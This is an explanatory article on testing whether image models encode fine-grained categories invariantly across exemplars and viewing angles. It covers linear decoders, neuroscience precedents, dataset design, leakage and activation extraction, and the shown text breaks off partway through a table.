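# Testing whether image models represent fine-grained categories invariantly across exemplars and orientations

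## What the test asks and where it comes from

Cross-exemplar and cross-orientation decoding tests whether an image model, meaning a neural network that takes a picture as input, represents a category in the same way for every member and at every viewing angle. A researcher trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity for some individuals at some angles, then tests the classifier on individuals or angles left out of training. Neuroscientists developed this kind of test for brain scans, and it can be used on artificial networks with few changes.

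In an invented example, a model correctly names the species in photographs of two kinds of gull, A and B. There are 20 birds of each species, each photographed at 8 yaw angles (turns about a vertical axis) 45 degrees apart, which makes 2 × 20 × 8 = 320 images. The model may compute a single property, such as the length of the bill relative to the head, that separates A from B for any bird from any side. Or it may use the wing pattern when a bird stands side-on and the shape of the face when the bird looks into the camera, along with other cues that fit only a few birds. Both kinds of model could produce identical labels on these 320 images. The test distinguishes them by checking whether the features that separate the species for some birds at some angles also separate them for a new bird at a new angle.

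### Activation vectors and decoders

A neural network processes an image in successive stages called layers. Each layer consists of many units, and each unit computes one number from its inputs. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an image is called the activation vector. If the layer has 1,000 units, each gull photograph becomes a list of 1,000 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with 1,000 axes. A feature is a property that these activations encode, such as how dark the wing is. Sometimes a single unit encodes a feature, but often the feature corresponds to a direction across many units, so no single unit would reveal it.

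A decoder is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a label from activation vectors. It multiplies each unit's activation by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold:

d = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − t

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, t is the threshold and d is the decision variable. If d is positive, the decoder labels the image species A, and if d is negative, species B. Images with d = 0.1 and d = 5 both get the label A, so d contains information that the label doesn't. The decoder is trained by choosing weights and a threshold that give d the correct sign for the training images. It is deliberately simple. A weighted sum of pixels would be poor at recognising gulls, so if a weighted sum of activations does well, the layer is mostly responsible.

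However, success on the training images means very little. With 1,000 units and only 320 images, some set of weights will almost always separate the images perfectly, even with randomly shuffled species labels. Researchers therefore test the decoder on images held out from training. In *Visual Representations*, a review of decoding in vision science, Robinson, Quek and Carlson (2023) give the usual rule of inference, which is that the activity patterns contain information about the distinction if accuracy on held-out data is reliably above chance. Chance for two equally common gull species is 50%.

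The held-out images determine what the test can show. Suppose the researcher sets aside 80 of the 320 gull photographs at random. Nearly every bird in the test set will also appear in the training set at some other angle, so the decoder could score well by matching individual birds. Cross-exemplar decoding prevents this by keeping every image of certain birds out of training, while cross-orientation decoding keeps out every image taken at certain angles. A joint hold-out does both. The decoder trains on, for instance, 15 birds of each species at 6 angles (180 images) and is tested only on the other 5 birds of each species at the other 2 angles (20 images). The joint test leaves out the remaining 120 images, which combine a familiar bird with a new angle or a new bird with a familiar angle.

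### Exemplars, orientations and fine-grained categories

An exemplar is one individual member of a category, such as a particular gull, and counts once no matter how many photographs show it. The invented set has 320 images of 40 exemplars.

Orientation is how the object is turned relative to the camera. Rotation in the image plane, like turning a photograph on a table, keeps the same surfaces visible and changes only their positions. Rotation in depth is a harder problem because it changes which surfaces are visible. When a gull turns from side-on to face the camera, most of the wing disappears and the breast comes into view, so the new picture can't be made by rearranging the old one.

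Any study that rotates a gull in depth also involves mirror reflection, because a gull is roughly symmetrical from left to right. If the bird faces the camera at 0 degrees, the views at 45 and 315 degrees are nearly mirror images, as are those at 90 and 270 and those at 135 and 225. A feature that doesn't distinguish left from right will stay about the same across such a pair, even if it changes between all other views.

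A fine-grained category shares its overall shape and parts with the categories it must be distinguished from. A gull and a teapot have different outlines, and almost any feature distinguishes them from any angle, but two gull species have the same parts in nearly the same arrangement, so they often differ less than two views of one bird do. Human faces pose the same problem. Anzellotti and Caramazza (2014) explain in *The neural mechanisms for the recognition of face identity in humans* that recognising a person requires distinguishing very similar images, such as the front views of two faces, while grouping very different ones, such as a front view and a profile of the same person.

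### From invariance to a context-specific code

Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, describe a continuum of how much a code for a property changes with context. For the gulls, the property is species and the context is the individual bird or its orientation. The continuum runs from an invariant code, which does not change at all, to a context-specific code, which represents the category in a completely different way at each orientation or for each exemplar. Between these ends, a tolerant code is closer to invariance and a sensitive code is closer to context-specificity. Most real codes probably fall somewhere in the middle.

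A layer with two units is enough to show the differences. The values in the table are invented, and each pair of numbers is the activation vector for a typical bird. A decoder trains only on the side-on birds, and the last column gives its decision variable for birds facing the camera.

| Code | A, side-on | B, side-on | A, facing | B, facing | d for A and B, facing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1 and −1 |
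| Tolerant | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.8, −0.3) | 0.8 and −0.8 |
| Context-specific | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0 and 0 |
| Equivariant | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | −1.5 and −1.5 |

The decoder for the first three codes uses only unit 1. Under the invariant code, it works exactly as well after the turn as before. Unit 2 changes with orientation, but this doesn't affect the decoder, and it means the layer can represent how the bird is turned while the code for its species stays the same. Under the tolerant code, the labels are still correct, but the decision variable moves towards zero, which can't be detected from accuracy alone.

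Under the context-specific code, the decoder has no signal to use once the birds face the camera. A new decoder trained on the facing birds would read unit 2 and classify them perfectly. A decoder trained on both orientations would also be perfect, because the sum of the two units is 1 for species A and −1 for species B in every case. A high score on mixed orientations therefore can't establish that a code is invariant, since a wholly context-specific code can achieve it too. Such a code fails only when the decoder is tested on an orientation that was missing from its training.

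Equivariance means that activations change in a regular, predictable way when the object is turned, whether the change is large or small. In the last row of the table, a 90-degree turn of the bird turns the activation vector by 90 degrees for both species. The side-on decoder (unit 1 minus a threshold of 1.5) labels every facing bird as B and scores 50%. The activations still distinguish the species, since the vector for A is always twice as long as the vector for B, but a weighted sum cannot compute length. A researcher who knew the rule could turn each vector back and reuse the decoder. Mathematically, invariance is the special case of equivariance in which turning the object leaves the activations unchanged. A merely tolerant or context-specific code need not follow any rule.

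### From decoding brain scans to decoding across conditions

The method comes from multi-voxel pattern analysis (MVPA), which is used to decode stimuli or mental states from brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. Researchers used to compare signal strength one voxel at a time. In MVPA, they train a classifier on the pattern across voxels, which is much like an activation vector. Robinson and colleagues explain that this is more sensitive because two conditions may be indistinguishable in any single voxel and still be almost perfectly separable in the joint pattern.

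Brain-computer interfaces that record electrical activity from the scalp have used multivariate classification since at least the 1980s, according to *MVPA-Light*, a paper that introduces a software toolbox for multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA). James Haxby and colleagues popularised the method in cognitive neuroscience with a 2001 study of how the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, responds to faces and objects. It became a mainstream tool towards the end of that decade. Machine-learning researchers call a decoder that they train on a network's layers a linear probe, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as essentially equivalent to MVPA.

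Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, review the step from ordinary decoding to training in one condition and testing in another. They observe that any held-out test already requires some consistency, because what the classifier extracts from one part of the data has to work on another part. Cross-classification is stricter because the two parts differ in kind. For example, a classifier might be trained on brain activity from seeing objects and tested on activity from touching them.

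The transfer step is most clearly useful when ordinary decoding succeeds and transfer fails. Kaplan and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Dinstein and colleagues in which people either performed or watched the three gestures of rock, paper, scissors. Using activity in the anterior intraparietal sulcus, a classifier could distinguish the gestures when people performed them and also when they watched them. A classifier trained on one condition and tested on the other did no better than chance. The region may have held separate, intermingled populations of neurons for performing and watching, which would correspond to the context-specific row of the table.

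In 2010, however, Oosterhof and colleagues reported successful transfer in the same region, and the review suggests that a better way of selecting voxels may explain the difference. The same group later found that transfer between performing and watching an action appeared only when people saw the action from a first-person perspective.

Failed transfer is therefore ambiguous. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the voxels that best separate the classes in one condition need not be the ones that carry over to the other. With the gulls, a decoder trained on side-on birds may put nearly all its weight on the wing pattern, because nothing else works as well side-on, and almost none on a head shape that would also have worked from the front. Transfer could then fail even though the representation contains a shared feature.

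Transfer can also depend on its direction. In one experiment on hand movements, a classifier transferred from imagined to performed actions but not the other way round, and the review recommends reporting both directions so that researchers can't report only the better one. It also proposes treating the best accuracy within a single condition as a "soft ceiling" for transfer. If a decoder trained on side-on gulls reaches only 70% on new side-on gulls, 65% on facing gulls is a good result. Transfer could also succeed without any shared code for the object itself if one object attracts more attention than another, whether people see it or hear it.

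### A precedent: face identity across head views

The closest precedent in brain imaging is a study of faces. In *Disentangling the Representation of Identity from Head View*, Guntupalli, Wheeler and Gobbini (2017) scanned 13 people while they looked at 20 photographs of four strangers, two men and two women, each shown in five head views (both full profiles, both half profiles and the front). The participants had watched short videos of the four faces the day before. On each trial they saw one image three times in quick succession, with small shifts in size and position, and pressed one of two buttons to report whether the person was the same as on the previous trial.

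The team then ran two analyses with a linear classifier. To decode identity, they trained it on all four people at four of the five views, then tested whether it could identify which of the four was shown at the remaining view. They repeated this until each view had served as the test. This amounts to cross-orientation decoding. To decode head view, they trained the classifier on three people at all five views, then tested whether it could identify which of the five views was shown in images of the fourth person. This amounts to cross-exemplar decoding, with head view as the category.

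The results for four regions that respond more to faces than to objects were as follows.

| Region | Identity, new view (chance 25%) | Head view, new person (chance 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | no different from chance | 44.2% |
| Fusiform face area | 36.5% | 29.2% |
| Anterior temporal face area | 30.8% | no different from chance |
| Posterior superior temporal sulcus | no different from chance | no different from chance |

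A separate search across the whole cortex, one small disc at a time, found the strongest transfer of identity outside these regions, in the right inferior frontal cortex, with a peak accuracy of 41.2%. Accuracy for head view peaked at 65.4%, in a large area that included the early visual cortex, the occipital face area and part of the fusiform face area. Both figures are maxima over many discs, so they run a little high, but the pattern is still informative. Early regions carry head view in a form that generalises across people, the fusiform face area carries both head view and identity, and regions further along carry identity in a form that generalises across views.

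Recordings from single neurons in monkeys provide similar evidence. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, summarise a progression through the monkey's face regions from view-specific codes, through a region where mirror-image views lie close together, to a code for identity that is almost view-invariant. Guntupalli and colleagues found traces of mirror symmetry in the human fusiform face area too, but this result needs caution, because *A unifying model for discordant and concordant results in human neuroimaging studies* attributes such findings in humans to differences in overall signal strength between face views that the analyses had not properly normalised. The location of the identity code is also open to dispute. In a review three years earlier, Anzellotti and Caramazza had favoured the right anterior temporal lobe over any frontal region.

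The design does not fully address the gull question. Each identity had only one person, so the team could not hold out a person and still test for that identity, and no test image combined a new person with a new view. A species has many members, so a gull test can hold out both individual birds and orientations. The team also describes the frontal code as view-invariant, but a score of 41.2% against a chance level of 25% is only evidence that the code is not wholly context-specific, which falls well short of invariance.

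### What changes in a network

Much of the uncertainty in the face study comes from the scanner. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that a researcher can observe every unit of an artificial network at once, under any experimental condition. A voxel blends the activity of all the neurons inside it. Soto and Narasiwodeyar show that this can make a context-specific code look invariant. If different sets of neurons encode a property in two contexts, but both sets occupy the same voxels in the same proportions, the voxel pattern will be identical in both contexts. Reading each unit separately removes this source of error, although averaging over groups of units before decoding can reintroduce it.

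Measurement noise normally disappears too. A network with its random components switched off is a deterministic function, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls observations of networks exact and experiments on them perfectly reproducible. Presenting the same gull photograph thirty times would therefore add nothing. All the variation comes from the birds and the angles, so more data has to mean more of either. The lack of noise also changes how to interpret a weak score. The 36.5% in the fusiform face area could reflect a weak code for identity or a strong code measured noisily. But if a decoder scores 60% on new gulls in a model, the explanation has to lie in the model's code, the decoder or the choice of images.

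The test is easier to repeat on a model than on people. The face study needed 13 volunteers and ten scanning runs for each of them, while a researcher can pass the 320 gull images through a model again for every layer, every split of the birds and every pair of angles. Lindsay points out that such easy access also rules out some explanations for a puzzling result. Neuroscientists can attribute one to an unrecorded brain region or a shift in the animal's state, but researchers studying a network cannot. If the result still makes no sense, their tools of analysis may be at fault.

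## Choosing the categories, exemplars and orientations

### The crossed design and its empty cells

The invented gull set fully crosses 2 species with 8 yaw angles. Each species has its own 20 birds, and each bird appears once at every angle, so each of the 16 cells contains 20 images. Because both species occur equally often at every angle, an image's angle gives no clue to its species.

*PUG* (2023), which introduces several sets of realistic computer-rendered images, illustrates their benefit with an elephant. The same 3D elephant appears on a road and in a museum, so if a model recognises it only on the road, the change of background must have caused the failure. In an ordinary photo collection, the museum picture would show a different elephant, so nobody could tell whether the animal or the background caused the failure.

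Photographs from the web rarely fill the cells evenly. Suppose people mostly photograph species A in profile, and a researcher's 320 downloaded images divide like this:

| | Profile (90° and 270°) | Other six angles |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 128 images | 32 images |
| Species B | 40 images | 120 images |

A decoder could label every profile view as species A and every other view as species B. It would be right on 128 + 120 = 248 images, or 77.5%, without using any difference between the species. Testing it on new birds from the same websites wouldn't reveal the problem, because their images have the same imbalance. In the crossed set, this rule is right on 40 + 120 = 160 images, or 50%.

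The imbalance can also make transfer fail even when the model has a shared feature. If the researcher holds out the rear view, the decoder will have learned from the other views that birds not in profile are usually B. This shifts the decision variable towards B for every rear view, which lowers accuracy even if the layer has a species feature that works from behind.

The simplest fix is to discard images until every cell has the same number, but this leaves far fewer images. Species A has only about 5 images at each angle outside profile, so the balanced set would have 5 × 16 = 80 images instead of 320. If a cell is empty, the researcher has to drop that angle for both species.

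Holding out cells for the test is safe as long as the training data has the same gap for both species. If the decoder trains on side views of B but never on side views of A, it may learn that side views mean B. An experiment in *PUG* illustrates the risk, although it trained a whole network and varied backgrounds, not angles. A network trained on 50 backgrounds identified animals on 14 new ones with 80% accuracy. Showing some of the animals on every background during training made performance worse, perhaps because the network learned to associate the extra backgrounds with those animals. But the same change helped with surface textures, so uneven training data isn't always harmful.

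### Rival categories

Good rival categories have the same parts, outline and usual posture, and differ in details visible from several sides. *Fine-Grained 3D Shape Classification with Hierarchical Part-View Attentions* (2020) describes the difficult case as large variation within each subcategory and small variation between subcategories. Two gull species of the same size fit this description. Even well-matched rivals may differ in average brightness, colour or outline, so the researcher must match these properties or measure them separately.

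The difference between two categories may also be invisible from some angles. *A Large-Scale Car Dataset for Fine-Grained Categorization and Verification* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2015) shows two sport utility vehicles that look very similar from the side but quite different from the front. If the side view contained nothing to tell such a pair apart, no decoder could transfer from front to side, and the failure would not be evidence about the model.

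Yang and colleagues also trained networks to recognise 431 car models from one viewpoint at a time. Accuracy was 42.8% from the side, 43.1% from the rear, 52.4% from the front, 56.3% from the front corner and 59.8% from the rear corner. The viewpoints had different numbers of photographs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of viewpoint. But the full collection has more side views than front views, which suggests that the side is less informative. A gull researcher can check for uninformative angles by training a decoder at each of the 8 angles and testing it on different birds at the same angle. If neither this decoder nor an expert birdwatcher can separate the species at some angle, poor results at that angle shouldn't count as a failure to transfer.

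A network can separate the categories using cues that the test is not meant to measure. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on close-ups of eight car parts, taillights gave the best accuracy, and they suspected that one reason was the car's model name printed nearby. Reading that name from behind would not help a network recognise the car from the front. In gull photographs, coloured leg rings would be a similar cue if field workers had put them on only one species. The researcher should choose birds without rings or paint the rings out of the images.

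The label must also correspond to a single appearance. Cars are classified by make, model and year, and Audi sold three versions of one model between 2009 and 2011. Yang and colleagues pooled the years, which is reasonable for naming cars but means that two exemplars of one category may have different headlights. Gulls have a similar problem, since young birds are brown and can take several years to grow adult plumage. If a decoder trained on adults fails on young birds, the species may just have no appearance common to both ages. It's easiest to restrict the set to adults in one season. A more ambitious design would include both ages in equal numbers for each species.

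### Why exemplars set the sample size

The test is meant to support a claim about a species, so the sampling unit has to be the individual bird, not the photograph. Eight photographs of one gull share its bill, its worn feathers and any other peculiarities, so if the decoder gets one of them wrong, it will probably get others wrong too.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent images the set is worth:

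effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of images, m is the number of images per bird and ρ is the correlation between the decoder's errors on two images of the same bird. The 320 images count as 320 independent images if ρ is 0, about 71 (320 / 4.5) if ρ is 0.5, and 40, the number of birds, if ρ is 1.

The formula also shows that adding birds helps more than adding angles. Photographing the same 40 birds at 16 angles gives 640 images, which count as about 75 independent images if ρ is still 0.5. Photographing 80 birds at the original 8 angles also gives 640 images, but they count as about 142. Any significance test has to treat the bird, not the photograph, as its unit.

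The joint test described earlier uses 20 images of just 10 birds, so one atypical bird, such as a moulting gull, would account for 10% of the score. Repeating the test with different birds held out reduces the influence of any one bird, but there are still only 40 birds in total.

A very large image set can therefore have too few exemplars for this test. The animal set in *PUG* crosses 70 animals with 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, for a total of 215,040 images. Each animal appears in 3,072 images, but they all show the same 3D model. A researcher can hold out a camera orientation but can't hold out an elephant, because the set has no other elephant to train on. Similarly, the face study could not hold out a person and still test for that person's identity.

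### Leakage between exemplars

Leakage occurs when the training data contains something specific to the test images. The basic protection is to split the data by exemplar, so that no object appears in both training and testing. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses an 80/20 split of this kind to train linear classifiers on nine image models. *A Light Touch Approach to Teaching Transformers Multi-view Geometry* (2022) likewise uses 18,241 objects for training and a separate 18,265 for testing.

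Such a split works only if the researcher knows which images show the same individual. Three people may photograph the same gull and upload it as three birds. A used car may be advertised again when its new owner sells it, and a furniture catalogue may list one armchair in four fabrics as four products. Among 3D models, near-duplicates are usually recoloured copies. Each set of near-duplicates should count as one exemplar and stay on the same side of the split. Searching for unusually similar pairs of images will find many of them, but probably not two photographs of the same bird from opposite sides.

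Different birds of the same species can also share a background. If every photograph of species A comes from one beach colony, a decoder can identify the species from the beach. Simon, Rodner and colleagues traced which parts of a bird photograph contributed most to a network's answer in *The whole is more than its parts?*. The important regions lay on the head, belly and tail for common poses, but shifted towards the background for rare ones. In one misclassified image, the answer seemed to depend mostly on the background. Backgrounds could therefore matter most at the unusual angles that a cross-orientation test needs. Photographing both species at the same sites removes this clue. If that isn't possible, the researcher can hold out whole sites or replace the backgrounds.

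A bird left out of the decoder's training data may still have appeared in the image model's. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text, was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. If these included several views of one gull, each captioned with the species name, CLIP could have learned to give those pictures similar activations. The decoder would then transfer between views of that bird even if CLIP had no feature that works for gulls in general.

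A model may have seen a dataset's images even if the dataset was released after the model was trained, because product photographs and car adverts are often public long before a researcher collects them. New photographs of new birds are the safest choice. If the model's training images are public, the researcher can search them instead. The researcher can also compare the model's performance on older pictures and on pictures taken after its training ended, and treat a large drop on the newer ones as a possible sign that it has seen the older ones.

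### Turning the picture and turning the object

Rotating a photograph of a bird in the image plane is easy and keeps the same feathers visible, but it leaves traces in the image. A square photograph turned by 45 degrees no longer fills its square frame, and software usually fills the empty corners with black. Cropping out these corners leaves an upright square with half the original area, so the bird must be small enough to fit. A better solution is to apply the same circular mask to every image, including the unrotated ones.

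Rotating a photograph by 45 degrees also blurs it slightly, because most pixels fall between the points of the new grid and the software has to estimate their values by averaging neighbours. A 90-degree turn needs no averaging. In a set with 45-degree steps, the images at half the angles would therefore be slightly blurred, which might hide fine plumage detail. Rotating a much larger photograph and then shrinking it makes the difference negligible.

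Traces of rotation, such as black corners, are the same for both species, so they can't reveal the label in a crossed design. They can still reduce transfer, and the researcher might then blame orientation for a failure that the black corners caused. Rotating the picture also rotates the light and the horizon. A gull rotated by 180 degrees is upside down with its back lit from below, and few models will have been trained on many images like that.

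Rotation in depth avoids these artefacts if the researcher photographs or renders the object again at each angle. But parts of the object come in and out of view as it turns, so perfect transfer would require the model to use something that stays visible at every angle.

Vision scientists call a view accidental when the camera happens to line up with an object in a way that hides its true shape, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that CLIP's five best guesses included the right category of household product for 68.7% of ordinary views, 42.6% of views they considered uncommon in training data, and 3.0% of accidental views. A gull is never as flat as a painting, but an exactly head-on view still hides the length of its bill and most of its wing. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) avoids perfectly aligned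 views by shifting all its camera angles by 10 degrees.

### Zero degrees, step size and mirror images

Zero degrees must refer to the same view for every exemplar. If an assistant measures orientation from the bill for half the gulls and from the tail for the rest, holding out 0 degrees will remove front views of the first group and rear views of the second. Many front and rear views will remain in training, labeled 180 degrees, so the cross-orientation test will become an ordinary cross-exemplar test without anyone noticing.

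Automatic alignment can cause this error. *3DRealCar* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2024) aligned 3D scans of cars by finding each car's main axis. That axis runs from bumper to bumper but doesn't show which end is the front, so the method could leave a car facing backwards, and the team corrected such cases by hand. *MVGBench* (2025) also relied on choosing frontal views by hand for objects from two large collections of real photographs.

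Some datasets have no common zero point for orientation across objects. *PInVerify* (2026), a benchmark for systems that move around an object to identify it, divides the views into six sectors, starting from the position of each object's first picture. That suits its purpose, but sector 1 may show the front of one chair and the back of another. Some objects, such as round tables, have no front. For gulls, the body axis from breast to tail is a sensible reference, but the researcher should leave out birds with turned heads, because their faces can appear as they would in a front view even when their bodies are side-on.

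The errors in the orientation labels also need to be small relative to the step between orientations. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) sorted photographs into bins 15 degrees apart and reported the error for each category. For stoves, the average error was 0.01 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.28 degrees, which is small enough to keep the bins distinct. Camera height should stay constant or vary in the same way at every angle.

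The spacing between orientations determines how hard the test is. If the researcher has a picture every 5 degrees and holds out the 90-degree view, the decoder has already trained on other birds of the same category at 85 and 95 degrees, which look almost identical. Even a representation that changes completely over a quarter turn could pass. With 45-degree steps, the nearest training view is 45 degrees away. Steps of 90 degrees would make the test harder, but they leave only four views, too few to tell whether decoder accuracy declines gradually or suddenly.

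Fine steps in orientation remain useful if the researcher holds out a whole range. For example, the researcher could test the decoder on the views between 45 and 135 degrees after training it on all the others. Plotting accuracy against distance from the nearest training angle then shows how quickly transfer declines.

Mirror images complicate the choice of which angles to hold out. Besides the three near-mirror pairs already described, such as 90 and 270 degrees, the gull set has front and rear views that are each roughly their own mirror image. In 24 of the 28 ways to hold out two of the 8 angles, at least one held-out view has its mirror partner in training. The four exceptions are the three mirror pairs and the combination of front and rear.

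Two runs are enough to measure the difference. The researcher holds out 90 and 270 degrees in one run, and 180 and 270 in the other. Both runs train on the remaining six angles, which include the nearest neighbours of 270, but only the second includes its mirror partner, 90. If accuracy at 270 is much higher in the second run, the decoder has benefited from left-right symmetry and not from a feature that stays the same at every orientation. Some image models respond similarly to mirror images, so the two results belong in separate cells of the final table.

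Shifting every angle by 10 degrees would remove the exact mirror pairs. The views would lie at 10, 55, 100 degrees and so on, and the mirror image of each would be at least 20 degrees from any view in the set. Near-mirrors would remain, so they would still need to be tested separately.

### Renderings, turntables and web photographs

Rendered 3D objects give the most control. The software can fix the light, background and camera height and produce every cell of the design. *PUG* reports about one second per image on a single graphics processor, so the 320 gull pictures would take under six minutes at that rate. The supply of distinct 3D birds limits the number of exemplars, since 20 colourings of one gull model don't count as 20 exemplars.

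Rendered objects can also look unrealistic. *ABO* (Collins, Goel and colleagues, 2021) tested four 3D reconstruction networks trained on ShapeNet, a collection of simple synthetic objects. All four did much worse on more detailed models of real products from the same categories. Conversely, a model trained on photographs might fail to transfer between plastic-looking renders of gulls but still do well with photographs of living ones.

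Photographing an object on a turntable captures its real surfaces and keeps the background still while the object turns. Walking around the object with a camera is easier for large things like cars, but the background then changes with the viewing angle, and one side is usually in shade. Neither method works well for wild gulls, because they move. Museum specimens would stay still but look somewhat less realistic.

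A middle way combines real colours and textures with controlled camera angles. Liu, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *UnCommon Objects in 3D*, fitted a cloud of small coloured blobs, known as Gaussian splats, to a video of each object. Software can then render the cloud from a chosen set of angles. The quality of the renderings depends on the fit, though, so a side that the video barely covered will come out badly.

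Web photographs offer the most exemplars and the most natural images, but they usually show each individual once, at an angle the photographer preferred. Researchers can still partly cross the design by balancing species and angle, even if every picture shows a different bird. Every test image then comes from a new exemplar, and researchers can compare accuracy at familiar and new angles. But they can't test a familiar bird at a new angle, and differences between birds add noise to every comparison between angles.

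### Datasets that could support the test

CompCars, from Yang and colleagues, has fine-grained labels but uneven views. It averages 29.2 front-corner photographs per car model but only 8.0 from the rear, and the counts vary between models. *ABO*, from Collins and colleagues, has turntable images at regular steps, but its categories are broad, such as lamps and chairs.

*Common Objects in 3D* (Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues, 2021) introduced CO3D, a collection of videos of everyday objects, and Liu and colleagues later built a larger set of the same kind, uCO3D. iLab-20M contains images of toy vehicles on a turntable. According to *What can we learn about CNNs* (2015), the turntable moved 45 degrees at a time, as in the gull example. *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information* (2016) gives the full counts for iLab-20M. In *MADrive*, Karpikova, Selikhanovych and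 colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection of real cars, MAD-Cars, from videos in online sale adverts.

| Dataset | Categories | Exemplars | Views | Source of counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCars | 1,716 car models | 136,727 photographs of whole cars, individuals not identified | 5 viewpoint labels | Yang and colleagues |
| ABO | 63 classes of 3D model | 8,222 products on turntables; 7,953 3D models | every 5° or 15° on turntables; any angle for 3D models | Collins and colleagues |
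| CO3D | 50 | nearly 19,000 | video around each object | Reizenstein and colleagues |
| uCO3D | 1,070 | about 170,000 | video around each object | Liu and colleagues |
| iLab-20M | 15 | 704 toys | 8 turntable angles, 11 cameras | *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information* |
| PUG: Animals | 70 | 70 | 4 camera orientations | *PUG* |
| FG3D | 66 subcategories of aeroplane, car and chair | 24,730 3D shapes | any angle | *Fine-Grained 3D Shape Classification with Hierarchical Part-View Attentions* |
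| 3DRealCar | over 100 car brands | 2,500 cars | about 200 per car | Du and colleagues |
| MAD-Cars | about 150 car brands | about 70,000 cars | about 85 per car | Karpikova and colleagues |
| PInVerify | 18 | 335 | 6 sectors, 2 distances | *PInVerify* |

FG3D comes closest to a ready-made fine-grained crossed design. It averages about 265 shapes per aeroplane subcategory, 412 per car subcategory and 396 per chair subcategory, and a researcher can render all of them at the same 8 angles. The researcher must still choose subcategories with similar outlines, remove near-duplicate shapes and check that every object faces the same way.

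MAD-Cars is the most promising source of real images. It averages more than 450 cars per brand, so popular models should have dozens of exemplars, and its 85 frames around each car are about 4 degrees apart. The researcher would need to group the cars by model and label every frame with an angle measured from the same zero. Cells could be missing here too, because Karpikova and colleagues removed dark or obstructed frames and kept any car with at least 45 good ones, which could all show the same side. 3DRealCar has denser views and a corrected orientation, but it averages fewer than 25 cars per brand, so it could support only a few common models.

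iLab-20M has the right layout and at least 25 toys in each category. Its categories include tanks, helicopters and vans, however, which differ in outline, so most pairs would make the test too easy. The categories in CO3D and ABO are too broad for the same reason. Liu and colleagues call the categories of uCO3D fine-grained and have aligned the objects to a common orientation, so it's worth searching for closely matched pairs, but its labels are names of object types and not of particular models or species. MVImgNet, another large video collection, has about 220,000 objects but shows each from only part of the way round.

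Several smaller or more specialised car datasets each lack one factor the test needs. EPFL's *Multi-View Car Dataset* has a photograph every 3 to 4 degrees but only 20 cars. *CFV Dataset* (Catruna, Betiu and colleagues) labels each image with the car's identity and angle, but not its model. *Synset Boulevard* has synthetic images of many makes and models, all from the front. *Car-1000* (2025) covers 1,000 car models from 166 makers and is more up to date than Stanford Cars, which has 196 categories and no cars made after 2012. Neither of these two datasets was designed to control the viewing angle.

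Suitable photographs of birds are harder to find. The standard collection, CUB-200-2011, has 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species. Even if these were spread evenly across 8 angles, each species would have about 7 images per angle. A researcher who wants to run the gull test with real birds will probably have to take new photographs.

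## Extracting activations and deciding what counts as a feature

The researcher passes each of the 320 gull images through the model and records the activations at chosen layers. Most layers produce a grid or a set of lists, so the researcher has to decide how to turn this output into a single vector. That decision can change how well a decoder transfers between orientations, even when the model is the same.

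### How an image becomes a list of numbers

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, which gives a grid of numbers called a channel map. High numbers mark where the filter's pattern, such as a dark edge, appears. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of channel maps. Between stages, the network usually shrinks the grids, for example by keeping only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block. Later layers therefore have fewer positions, but they usually have more channels.

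VGG-16, an older network used in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The convolutional part turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into 512 channel maps of 7 × 7 positions, or 25,088 numbers. The researcher can join these into one vector or reduce each map to a single number. The fully connected layers have no grid, so each one's output is already a vector, with 4,096 numbers in each of the first two layers.

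A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. Many models add a class token, which belongs to no patch and starts with the same values for every image. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. In later layers, each patch token therefore also depends on the rest of the image, and the class token comes to summarize the whole image. Each layer adds its results to the tokens' existing values. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and often record activations from it.

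If each token has 768 numbers, concatenating all the patch tokens gives a vector of 150,528 numbers, while the class token or the average of the patch tokens has only 768. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses the class token for image-level measurements if a model has one, and otherwise averages the patch tokens. The class token is a poor choice in early layers because it may contain little information about the bird, even if the patch tokens already distinguish the species.

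### What averaging over positions removes

Suppose one channel responds to dark wingtips, and more strongly to those of species A. The invented channel map below has four positions in a row. The wingtip appears on the right of the picture at 90 degrees and on the left at 270.

| Bird | All four positions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A at 90° | (0, 0, 0, 8) | 2 |
| B at 90° | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 1 |
| A at 270° | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
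| B at 270° | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

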